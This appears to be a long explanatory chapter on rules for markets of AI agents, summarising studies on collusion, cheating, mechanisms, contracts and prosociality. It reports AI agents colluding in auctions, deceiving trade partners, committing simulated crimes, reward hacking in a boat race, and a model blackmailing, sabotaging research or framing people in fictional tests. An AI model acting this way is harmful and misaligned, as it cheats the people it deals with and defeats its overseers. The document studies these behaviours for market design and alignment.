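Leniency works best against cartels whose members can produce evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues' agents had made no agreement, and each could see only its own plans and the public prices. An operator could hand over its own agent's plans, but those would prove little about the competitor.

Sealed bids stop bidders from reacting to each other during an auction, but not from one auction to the next. Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 agents in repeated first-price auctions with two bidders who valued the item equally. Competition should have pushed both bids up to the full value. When the instructions emphasised that low bids mean higher profits, the two bidders together kept about 23% of the item's value, compared with about 1% when the instructions emphasised that high bids win more often. After each auction, the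 agents learned what bid would have won. A market could withhold this information to make coordination harder, but honest bidders would then learn less about prices and find it harder to check the auctioneer.

Second-price auctions are more vulnerable to an explicit cartel than first-price auctions. Suppose two agents value an item at 90 and 80, and agree that the second will not bid. The first bids 90 and pays nothing, instead of the 80 it would have paid. The second gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because to win it would have to pay 90 for something worth 80. In a first-price auction, the first agent would have to bid low to profit from the agreement. If it bid 10, the second could bid 11 and gain 69. A minimum price limits the seller's loss under either rule.

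Random matching prevents participants from choosing whom they deal with. If a seller secretly controls 10 of 100 inspector agents and the market picks one at random, the seller gets one of its own 10% of the time. If the seller can register another 900 for free, this rises to 91%, so random matching depends on a reliable identity scheme.

Random matching does little to break up a cartel when records are public. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players with permanent names cooperated even though they met a random partner each time, because everyone could see who had broken the rules. Sellers could likewise use public records to identify and punish anyone who cut prices. Hiding all records would prevent this but also destroy the reputations that deter false identities. The market operator could instead keep the full records private and tell traders only whether an agent is in good standing.

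### Releasing a technology to change the rules

A participant can also gain by influencing whoever sets the rules. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes how someone might do this by releasing an AI model that nobody ends up using.

In one example, a regulator chooses the rules under which Alice and Bob will bargain, such as whether they can exchange messages. Alice and Bob then each choose an AI model to bargain for them. The regulator wants the fairest result and can predict which models they will choose under each set of rules. With four models available, it chooses rules under which Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00.

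Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to the best rules available to it, which give a fairness score of 0.990. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but its release has raised Alice's earnings to 0.52 and lowered Bob's to 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such situations, using data on how 13 language models bargained, traded and persuaded. Adding a model sometimes helped one side and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases neither side used the added model. The simulations did not account for whether anyone would have wanted to release the added models, so this figure shows how often an opportunity might arise rather than how often people would exploit it.

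Refusing to change the rules is an unreliable defence, because the regulator's measure of success got worse in about 40% of cases when it kept its original rules after a new model appeared. Shapira and colleagues conclude that rules have to adapt to new technology, although Alice exploits this adaptation. In their example, keeping the new model out of the market would have avoided the problem, but the regulator would have needed to verify which models the agents were running.

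The data-set market could face a similar manoeuvre. It needs no deposits while its escrow test catches 90% of fakes. Suppose a large seller releases a free program that produces fakes that pass the test half the time. A seller with no genuine data could then earn 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 per fake, and the market would have to require a deposit of 80 to remove that profit. Honest sellers without 80 to spare would leave, and the large seller would take over their customers even if nobody used the program.

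## Testing rules in markets of AI agents

Theory shows how a trader should respond to a rule, but AI agents sometimes respond differently, as some models did when they bid too low in second-price auctions. A market designer therefore needs to test a rule on AI agents before relying on it. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes an established method in which researchers simulate the agents' interactions, use the results to build a model of the game the agents are playing, and then repeatedly analyse and refine that model.

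### Setting up a test

A test of a new rule needs a baseline, meaning the same market and the same agents without the rule. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether the rule prevented cheating or the agents would have been honest anyway.

The agents' instructions also affect behaviour, so the designer has to keep them the same and should report them. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which agents trade for individual users, tested five models under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure and adversarial instructions. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 under ordinary instructions to $33 under adversarial ones, so some users would have a reason to write adversarial instructions. Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers.

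A test should measure how much trade takes place as well as how often agents cheat, because a rule that stops all trade also stops all cheating. Suppose buyers want 100 data sets, and a designer compares two deposits with the baseline. A genuine sale gives the buyer and seller a combined gain of 90, while a fake costs the buyer 100. The last column leaves out the cheats' profits and the cost of holding the deposits.

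| Rule | Sales | Fakes | Honest participants' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 3,300 |
| Small deposit | 90 | 5 | 7,150 |
| Very large deposit | 10 | 0 | 900 |

The very large deposit eliminates fakes but leaves honest participants worse off than having no rule.

An open market will contain many models, so the designer should test several, both separately and together. Some test agents should cheat at every opportunity, to show how much damage the market rule allows. Others should search for new ways to profit. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) automated this search in four economic games by repeatedly adjusting an opponent to raise its profit. Such opponents exploited agents that otherwise played well, so testing only against a fixed list of attacks can make agents look safer than they are. Many of the successful attacks stopped working after the researchers added rules based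 on them to the target agent's instructions.

Finally, the designer has to repeat the test, because chance can make a large difference. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town in which ten agents could commit crimes such as theft and intimidation. In one experiment, they compared two ways of proving reported crimes and ran each five times. The number of crimes per run ranged from 2 to 123 when a signed record proved every reported crime, and from 21 to 68 when proof depended on witnesses. A single run of each could have made either system look far better, but the totals over five runs were almost equal, at 260 and 267.

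### Four mechanisms in CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, kept the games and models the same and changed only the mechanism. They used four social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2.
- In the public goods game, three players can pay into a shared pot that grows by half.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5, and the cheaper seller takes profit from the other.
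- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points and had every combination of models play three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

With repetition, the same players met again and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's previous partners, and so on.

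CoopEval's mediator acts for any player who delegates the decision to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting, so a selfish player never earns less by delegating.

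A contract changes the payoffs instead. Defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does, so if each defector has to transfer 2 points to the other player, defecting loses 1 point overall. In CoopEval, each player designed and proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on which to use.

The table shows how the models scored on a scale where 0 is what they would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

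| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
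| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players if repeated games are likely enough to continue, so the differences in the table come from how well the models used them. Tewolde, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator a player only chooses whether to delegate, but a reputation has to be interpreted. The models did this badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

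Results also varied widely between models. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.868, while GPT-4o averaged 0.243 because it often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

An average across agents can also obscure poor results for individual models. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, though its results varied a lot between repetitions.

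The last column simulates users who gradually switch to whichever models earn more. With a mechanism in place, this selection pushed cooperation close to its maximum, partly because the models that used the mechanism badly became rare. An open market may not get the full benefit, since new users can keep arriving with weak agents. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

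### A marketplace with cheats

CoopEval included no agents built to cheat. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, added such agents to a simulated market with 18 honest agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, an older model. "Honest" only distinguishes the 18 from the cheats, because they were instructed to maximise their own gains and feel no loyalty to anyone.

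Each agent could produce one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods had a net gain of 6 − 2 = 4. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and a fifth of any unused stock spoiled each round. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

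Ng and Shen ran this market for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. After round 50, they added four agents that always cheated, followed by four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. By then, 16 of the 34 agents were cheats. The table shows the average honest agent's gains.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
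| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of neighbours, with public scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

With mediation, the agents voted on a design at the start and then chose whether to delegate each trade. If both sides delegated, the mediator program exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Honest agents ended up with 29% more than under communication alone.

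The market with communication alone did not collapse, even when nearly half the agents were cheats. Honest agents gained only 11% less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50. This baseline already included repeated dealings and an informal kind of reputation, because honest agents met the same neighbours throughout, kept a record of every partner's defections, and could warn the whole market about a cheat. The added cheats were also easy to recognise because they cheated every time.

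### Why contracts succeeded in one test and not the other

Contracts ranked first in CoopEval, but in the marketplace they did worse than communication alone. CoopEval's players voted on one contract for the whole group, so the group needed only one good proposal, and the software made the payments automatically. In the marketplace, each pair of agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out its own contracts. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, or 21%, although each breach carried a penalty of 6.

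The two tests also had different baselines. CoopEval's players almost always defected without a mechanism, so a contract could give them nearly all the benefits of cooperation. Ng and Shen's agents already traded successfully, so contracts had less cheating to prevent, and they added steps and the risk of a penalty. A designer should find out what goes wrong in a market before choosing a mechanism, since one that helps strangers who meet once may hinder regular partners.

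Ng and Shen also point to the number of trades, which fell from 12,563 with communication alone to 2,717 with contracts. But honest agents' gains fell by only 7%. Their gains per trade were about 1.7 with communication alone, 3.4 with mediation and 7.5 with contracts, so the trades under contracts were probably larger. The number of goods exchanged would measure volume better than the number of trades.

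### How firm the marketplace results are

Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation with cheats running on DeepSeek-V3, testing six versions of the cheats' instructions. The last version did the most damage, cutting honest agents' total by 13.3% to 1,350. Cheats following it cited real, checkable trades alongside accusations that nobody could verify, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also sent hundreds of bait offers. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less often than they had when facing the simple cheats.

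The first version of the instructions backfired, raising honest agents' total by 14%. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so chance could account for much of a 13.3% loss. They also ran each of the eight conditions once and used a single model throughout, so small differences in the ranking are unreliable. Because they attacked only mediation, their results do not show whether another mechanism would have withstood the same cheats better.

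The mediator was also assumed to be honest and to charge no fee. Together, the honest agents gained about 6,200 more with the mediator than with communication alone, or about 1.3 per mediated trade. If behaviour stayed the same, a fee of about 1.3 per mediated trade would cancel this advantage. A mediator in the data-set trade would also have a harder job, because it would have to test the file instead of just swapping goods of known quality.

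### Dropping partners that cheat

The marketplace condition that came second let agents cut links to neighbours that cheated and request new links. Ng and Shen based it on RepuNet, a system from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). RepuNet's 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model. Some had instructions to favour the group, and others to favour themselves. Agents could gossip, and after each encounter an agent assessed its partner in writing, scored the partner from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected.

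In one scenario, the agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. The final participation rate averaged 0.85 with RepuNet and 0.19 without it, over five runs each. The difference was larger in a prisoner's dilemma (0.93 against 0.09) and in an investment game (0.98 against 0.17).

Ng and Shen credit the rise in participation from 0.19 to 0.85 to agents' ability to cut links with defectors, but RepuNet also used reputations and gossip. Participation was still 0.81 without gossip, but only 0.29 without reputations. Ren and colleagues did not test the effect of cutting links separately.

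The ability to leave may still explain why reputation worked much better in RepuNet than in CoopEval. RepuNet's agents could leave a partner with a bad record, but CoopEval's players could not choose their partners and could punish one only by defecting. In the simpler version, that defection appeared on the punisher's own record without explanation. The marketplace results fit this explanation, since public scores did worse than communication alone, while scores combined with a choice of neighbours did better. But agents who saw only the scores could also refuse to trade with anyone they distrusted, and each condition ran only once. None of these tests let cheats return under a new name, and their doing so would weaken any system based on records.

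### Preventing cheating and punishing it

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. Costly sanctions, which let an agent spend 1 to take 3 from another, came last in their marketplace, and complaints came second to last. A complaint cost 1 to file, and if it succeeded, the cheat lost 5 and the victim received 3. Even a successful complaint therefore reduced the agents' combined wealth by 3.

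They attribute the poor result for sanctions to free-riding, because every agent would rather leave the punishing to others. But free-riding would have left gains at about the same level as with communication alone, and they were 41% lower in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. Unless this was chance, the agents were probably punishing one another, as o3-mini did in the public goods game.

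In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, software that blocked every criminal action kept crimes at zero in all five runs. The agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, and 260 and 267 under the two systems of sanctions. One agent, whose instructions asked it to create conflict, committed about 90% of the crimes in this set of experiments. In a follow-up that made reporting easier, the same agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the offender's next crime was one simulated hour.

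These sanctions were also too weak to deter a purely selfish agent. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report took 210 from the offender, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. The expected loss was about 69 points, so the penalty needed to be at least 242 to offset the gain. Even that might not have stopped the main offender, which treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. An operator that kept losing money could have rewritten the agent's instructions, but no operator had that role in these experiments.

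Punishment worked better when it did not depend on the victims. The automatic regulator in Ng and Shen's marketplace monitored all trades, issued warnings and fines, and suspended repeat offenders. Honest agents earned 7% more under it than under communication alone, and shared the gains more equally than under any other condition. Automatic fines also reduced collusion in the Cournot trial. The evidence against sanctions and complaints therefore applies mainly to making traders pay for enforcement, and little to penalties that a market operator imposes.

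Prevention is only as reliable as whoever controls it. In their last experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the software that blocked crimes and judged reports. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest. When the researchers made it cheat, it let one of its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. None of this cheating worked when each organisation itself checked the others' actions against a shared record.

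Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they tested, so they have an interest in the result, but they recorded their hypotheses before each study's main runs and reported every run. They used only Grok models, and the agents could not attack the record system. Their result is still a good reason to test any mediator or escrow service with a dishonest host as well as dishonest traders.

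Agents can also switch to whatever harmful actions the software still allows. In one run with a limited allowance for each type of crime, agents that had used up their allowance for intimidation turned to punching.

### From simulations to real markets

A forum post, *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, argues that simple games are poor evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. Models often respond more to a game's wording than to its structure, and they may know the classic games from their training data. An agent that is bad at pursuing its own interests may look cooperative. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The post recommends instead measuring traits across many tasks, such as how easily others can exploit an agent or whether it keeps promises that are against its interests.

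CoopEval hid the names of the games and actions but suggests that familiarity may still have helped the models in the prisoner's dilemma. Project Deal and Project Swap were closer to ordinary trade because they used real goods and real principals, though Anthropic's employees had little reason to cheat one another. A designer could go further by opening the actual market with low spending limits and inviting outsiders to try to profit by breaking its rules.

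Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, like the model cards AI companies issue. It would list what the mechanism requires, what its designers have proved about it, which version they tested, and what went wrong. The card for Ng and Shen's mediator, for example, would have to include the fact that the mediator charged nothing and could not cheat.

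## How far to rely on the agents' own honesty

The rules that did best in trials still depended on somebody's honesty. For example, Ng and Shen built their mediator so that it could not cheat. How much honesty a designer should count on is disputed.

Some designers want market rules that don't rely on agents' honesty at all. A market can check a payment, a deposit or a delivered file, but nobody can inspect an intention, and an operator can swap models at any time. Where cheating is profitable, dishonest sellers also tend to drive honest ones out of a market that relies on honesty. A rule that makes cheating unprofitable works on every entrant that responds to profit, including agents not yet built. Glynn's posts on blockchain markets come close to this position, which descends from Hume's maxim.

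Others want agents to have good character as well as rules to follow. A rule covers only what its author foresaw and its enforcer can observe, and a selfish agent will look for profit in whatever the rule leaves out. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) defends this view with a proof. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) likewise plans separately for shaping an AI's motives and for limiting its options. He wants motives that would prevent bad behaviour even where it could succeed.

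The economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that rules based on distrust damage the honesty they replace. People who would have behaved well for their own reasons notice that the law treats them as cheats, and some stop making the effort. The designer then needs stricter rules, which drive out more goodwill.

### Trades that selfish agents miss

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can get two selfish traders to make every worthwhile trade. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when those values can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No mechanism can then do all of the following:

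- complete every trade in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does
- make an honest report each trader's best choice if the other is honest
- leave each trader at least as well off, on average, as staying out
- run without a subsidy.

The difficulty already appears in Myerson's earlier example, where the object is equally likely to be worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. Trade is profitable in three of the four possible pairings, with gains of $20, $100 and $20, so the average gain per meeting is $140/4 = $35.

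If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, an $80 seller trades half the time, so it needs an average payment of at least $40 to take part. A $0 seller could pose as an $80 seller and collect the same $40 at no cost, so it must earn at least $40 by being honest. A $20 buyer gets the object half the time and will pay at most $10 on average. A $100 buyer posing as a $20 buyer would get $50 worth of goods for that $10, so it must also earn at least $40 by being honest. The seller has a half chance of being the $0 type and the buyer a half chance of being the $100 type, so together they need an average of at least $20 + $20 = $40. Their trades create an average of only $35, so an outsider would have to add at least $5 per meeting.

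Myerson's repaired rules need no subsidy because they sometimes cancel a worthwhile sale, which lowers the average gain to $33.33. Truthful traders would collect the full $35, so doing without honesty costs about 5% of the gains in this example. The loss shrinks towards zero as more buyers and sellers join a market, because each report has less influence on the price. When participants must share the cost of something they will all use, such as a common inspection service, the loss instead grows with the number of participants.

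### Contracts that leave things out

Traders also face circumstances their contract does not mention. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably did not intend the seller to have to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or the buyer to have to pay for rotten peas, even though the promise looks complete.

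An incomplete contract does not distinguish every future circumstance that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists and lawyers have found for such gaps. People cannot think of everything, and covering unlikely events costs more than it is worth. A court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties expect to know more later, so they leave the gap for renegotiation or a judge. One side may also keep quiet about a risk because mentioning it would reveal something useful to the other.

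Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward used to train an AI system has the same kind of gaps. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. They conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable. In principle, an AI system shares its designer's goal, unlike a human worker, who has their own aims. But once training has started on a faulty reward, the system may do well by that reward at the designer's expense, which creates a conflict of interest much like the one between an employer and an employee.

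Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A court will usually read "peas" as edible peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps from the surrounding norms and institutions, as people do. This ability would make an agent more useful to a market designer than a longer contract would, but the agent would also have to use those norms even when it could gain by ignoring them, and the rules cannot ensure that.

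### A loss that penalties cannot remove

Suppose that in one in ten data-set sales, the source of the records issues a correction after the buyer has ordered, and only the seller learns of it. Collecting the records again would cost the seller 10, while an uncorrected set is worth 120 to the buyer instead of 150. The market's test compares the file with the original records, and the contract does not mention corrections. A selfish seller therefore delivers the old file, passes the test and saves 10.

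The market could require every seller to collect its records again before delivery, but in nine sales out of ten this would achieve nothing.

| | Total gain without a correction | Total gain with a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish seller, no rule about corrections | 90 | 60 | 87 |
| Rule that every seller must collect the records again | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Seller that updates the file only when needed | 90 | 80 | 89 |

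Huang and colleagues generalise this problem. Their designer can write any rules it likes, but the rules can distinguish only certain groups of circumstances and must treat every circumstance within a group alike. In the example, "correction" and "no correction" belong to one group. For any set of rules M, the cooperation gap is

Δ(M) = average of [best possible total payoff − best total payoff in any selfish equilibrium].

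The crucial assumption, called strict incontractibility, is that under any permitted rules there is some chance of circumstances in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium. Every selfish equilibrium falls short of the best outcome in those circumstances and can at most match it in all others. Selfish equilibria therefore fall short on average, so Δ(M) is greater than zero.

The gap is at least the probability of the rarest circumstance multiplied by the smallest loss from any wrong choice. If the seller's only choice is whether to update, the smallest loss is the 10 wasted on an unnecessary update, so the gap is at least 0.1 × 10 = 1 per sale. The actual gap without a rule is 2.

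The proof is short because its assumption is strong, so it matters when that assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in strict social dilemmas, where defecting always pays, under either of two conditions. One is that some profitable defection leaves the same evidence as good behaviour, so any fine or bonus applies equally to both. The other is that the designer cannot make penalties larger than the temptation to defect. The uncorrected file resembles the first case, and a seller with almost nothing to lose resembles the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply if the rules can detect everything relevant and penalties have no limit.

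The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that parties need not describe future events in a contract if they can forecast the payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, because they could write the contract about the payoffs instead. Critics reply that real parties can rarely commit so firmly or calculate so well.

### How a prosocial agent closes the gap

A prosocial agent gives weight to others' welfare as well as its own or its principal's. In Huang and colleagues' model, it maximises

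V = u + λW,

where u is its own payoff, W is everyone's total payoff including its own, and λ is the weight it puts on the total. Updating a corrected data set lowers the seller's profit by 10 and raises the total by 20. The seller therefore updates if 20λ is at least 10, which means λ must be at least 0.5.

Huang and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium in every circumstance, provided that departing from it would reduce the total. The agents must also be able to tell which outcome is best. The seller in the example can tell because it knows about the correction. A prosocial seller that did not know about the correction would also deliver the old file.

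In this case, honesty alone would be enough. A seller that cared only about profit but never lied could report the correction and offer to update the file for an extra 20. The seller and the buyer would each earn 10 more than if the seller said nothing. A selfish seller that was willing to lie would report a correction on every order and collect the 20 each time.

A principal might also have doubts about a very prosocial agent. An agent that cared only about the total, W, would have no reason to prefer a price of 100 to one of 61, because the price only moves money between buyer and seller. An agent with a moderate λ would still bargain for its principal, since a better price raises u and leaves W unchanged.

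### Selfish and prosocial agents in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B) in 27,000 two-player games. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas and others were stag hunts, in which cooperating has the highest payoff if the other player also cooperates but is risky otherwise. Each player also chose between high and low effort, which no contract could detect.

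Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some were told to serve the group, and some were told neither. In one version of the games, agents chose without communicating. In another, they discussed and voted on a written agreement that nobody enforced. In a third, a coding agent turned their agreement into a program that enforced it. The table shows how often a pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, averaged over the five models.

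| Game and contract | Selfish instructions | Neither instruction | Prosocial instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32% | 82% | 98% |

Selfish agents under enforced contracts behaved much as the theory predicts. They cooperated 82% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98% in the stag hunt, but they often chose low effort, which the contracts could not control. The gap between selfish and prosocial agents was 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt. When the researchers removed the effort choice, the gap fell to 16 points in both games, a difference that could be due to chance.

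The near-perfect scores in the last column mostly show that models follow an instruction to serve the group. The middle column is more relevant to a designer who does not write the agents' instructions. Without an agreement, these agents did badly, and Huang and colleagues estimate that four of the five models put little or no weight on the other player's payoff. With either kind of agreement, the same models reached the best outcome at least 82% of the time on average. The agents without an agreement also could not communicate, so the discussion may have helped as much as the agreement.

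In a second set of experiments, agents fished from a shared pond over several months. Replacing an all-selfish group with an all-prosocial one raised the total catch by about 120 units and made the fish last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added only about 30 units. Enforced agreements did not increase the catch, and reduced it by about 28 units when the fish multiplied at a fixed, known rate. The agents had set their catch limits too low, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was clearly inefficient. Part of the shortfall therefore came from badly written contracts, which a better designer could have avoided.

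### Prosocial agents among selfish ones

Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict social dilemma, every participant earns more if all cooperate for the common good than if all are selfish. However, an individual participant does not necessarily gain by being prosocial. Huang and colleagues also report that a single defector can cause a shared resource to collapse, and that the defector may do better than its partners while the resource lasts.

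The same problem arises without a collapse. A seller that updates corrected data sets earns 30 instead of 40 on one sale in ten, so its average profit is 39 per sale. A selfish competitor earns 40, and buyers cannot tell the two apart. Operators that choose their software by profit will gradually choose the selfish kind.

If buyers could recognise a prosocial seller, they would gain an average of 3 per sale from its updates (30 in one sale out of ten) and could easily compensate it for the 1 it loses. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect each other's source code for prosociality before working together. But in their experiments, prosociality was an instruction in the prompt, and an operator could show a buyer that prompt and then run the agent with a different one. Training prosociality into the model would make it harder to remove, but the buyer would still have to verify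 which model was running.

No designer of an open market can make every entrant prosocial, so the proof does not give designers a usable alternative to rules. The proof is more useful to AI developers, who decide what kind of agents enter the market. They also need to know where prosociality helps and where it does harm. Huang and colleagues cite research by Caragiannis and colleagues, who found that altruism can make congestion worse when participants choose among crowded routes.

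### When rules drive out good conduct

Frey argued that rules and good character often affect each other, which makes them harder to combine. He pointed to Switzerland, where taxpayers evaded less in cantons that gave citizens more direct say over policy. This comparison is suggestive at best, because such cantons may differ in other ways, and experiments offer better evidence.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents sometimes collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed at that level after the centres abolished the fine.

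One explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher when they came late, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could pay for. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation based on incomplete contracts. The original agreement did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, and some may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the consequences were mild.

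Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control more directly in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, chose how many of 120 points to give up, and the other, the principal, received double that number. The principal could first impose a minimum. When the available minimum was 10 points, agents gave up about 17.5 on average if the principal imposed it and about 23 if the principal did not. The minimum prevented very small contributions but also discouraged larger ones. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment in 2012 and found the same kind of reaction, but it was usually too weak to leave principals worse off for imposing a minimum.

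Samuel Bowles, an economist who has collected many such experiments, concludes in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that the designer should change how incentives work instead of giving them up. He contrasts the day-care fine with a small Irish tax on plastic bags, which cut bag use by about 94% within weeks. A public campaign had explained the reasons for the tax beforehand, so paying it marked a shopper as someone who harmed the environment. The day-care centres gave no reason for their fine. On this view, a penalty can support good conduct if people see it as a statement of what they owe each other, rather than as a price or an insult.

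### Does crowding out affect AI agents?

There is little direct evidence of this effect in AI agents. They may not resent control, but the effect does not always depend on resentment. The parents in Gneezy and Rustichini's study may have changed their behaviour simply because they learned that the penalty was small. An agent that reads "late delivery: 10" in a market's rules could make the same inference and treat lateness as an option it can buy. A market might reduce this risk by stating that the seller must deliver on time and that the 10 is a penalty. This would need testing because agents are so sensitive to wording.

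Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough check for crowding out, although their study had a different aim. Agents given neither a selfish nor a prosocial instruction did slightly worse under enforced contracts than under unenforced ones in nine of the ten combinations of model and game. Selfish agents did better with enforcement on average, and prosocial agents did well either way. Frey's argument predicts this pattern for participants with some goodwill to lose.

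However, most of the individual differences are small compared with their margins of error. The enforced contracts also differed in other ways, since the agents knew when writing them that they would be binding, and the coding agent may have translated some of them badly. A proper test would give agents the same agreement with and without enforcement and compare their behaviour on something the contract doesn't cover. Until someone runs that test, a designer has no good reason to drop a penalty that works out of concern that AI agents will react badly to it.

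### How dependable is trained honesty?

Developers can train a model to be honest, but they cannot train it on every situation it will meet, just as a contract cannot cover every situation that might arise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dealing with this problem at Anthropic. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, gave in 22% of the time when fictional situations tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

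The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but its misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

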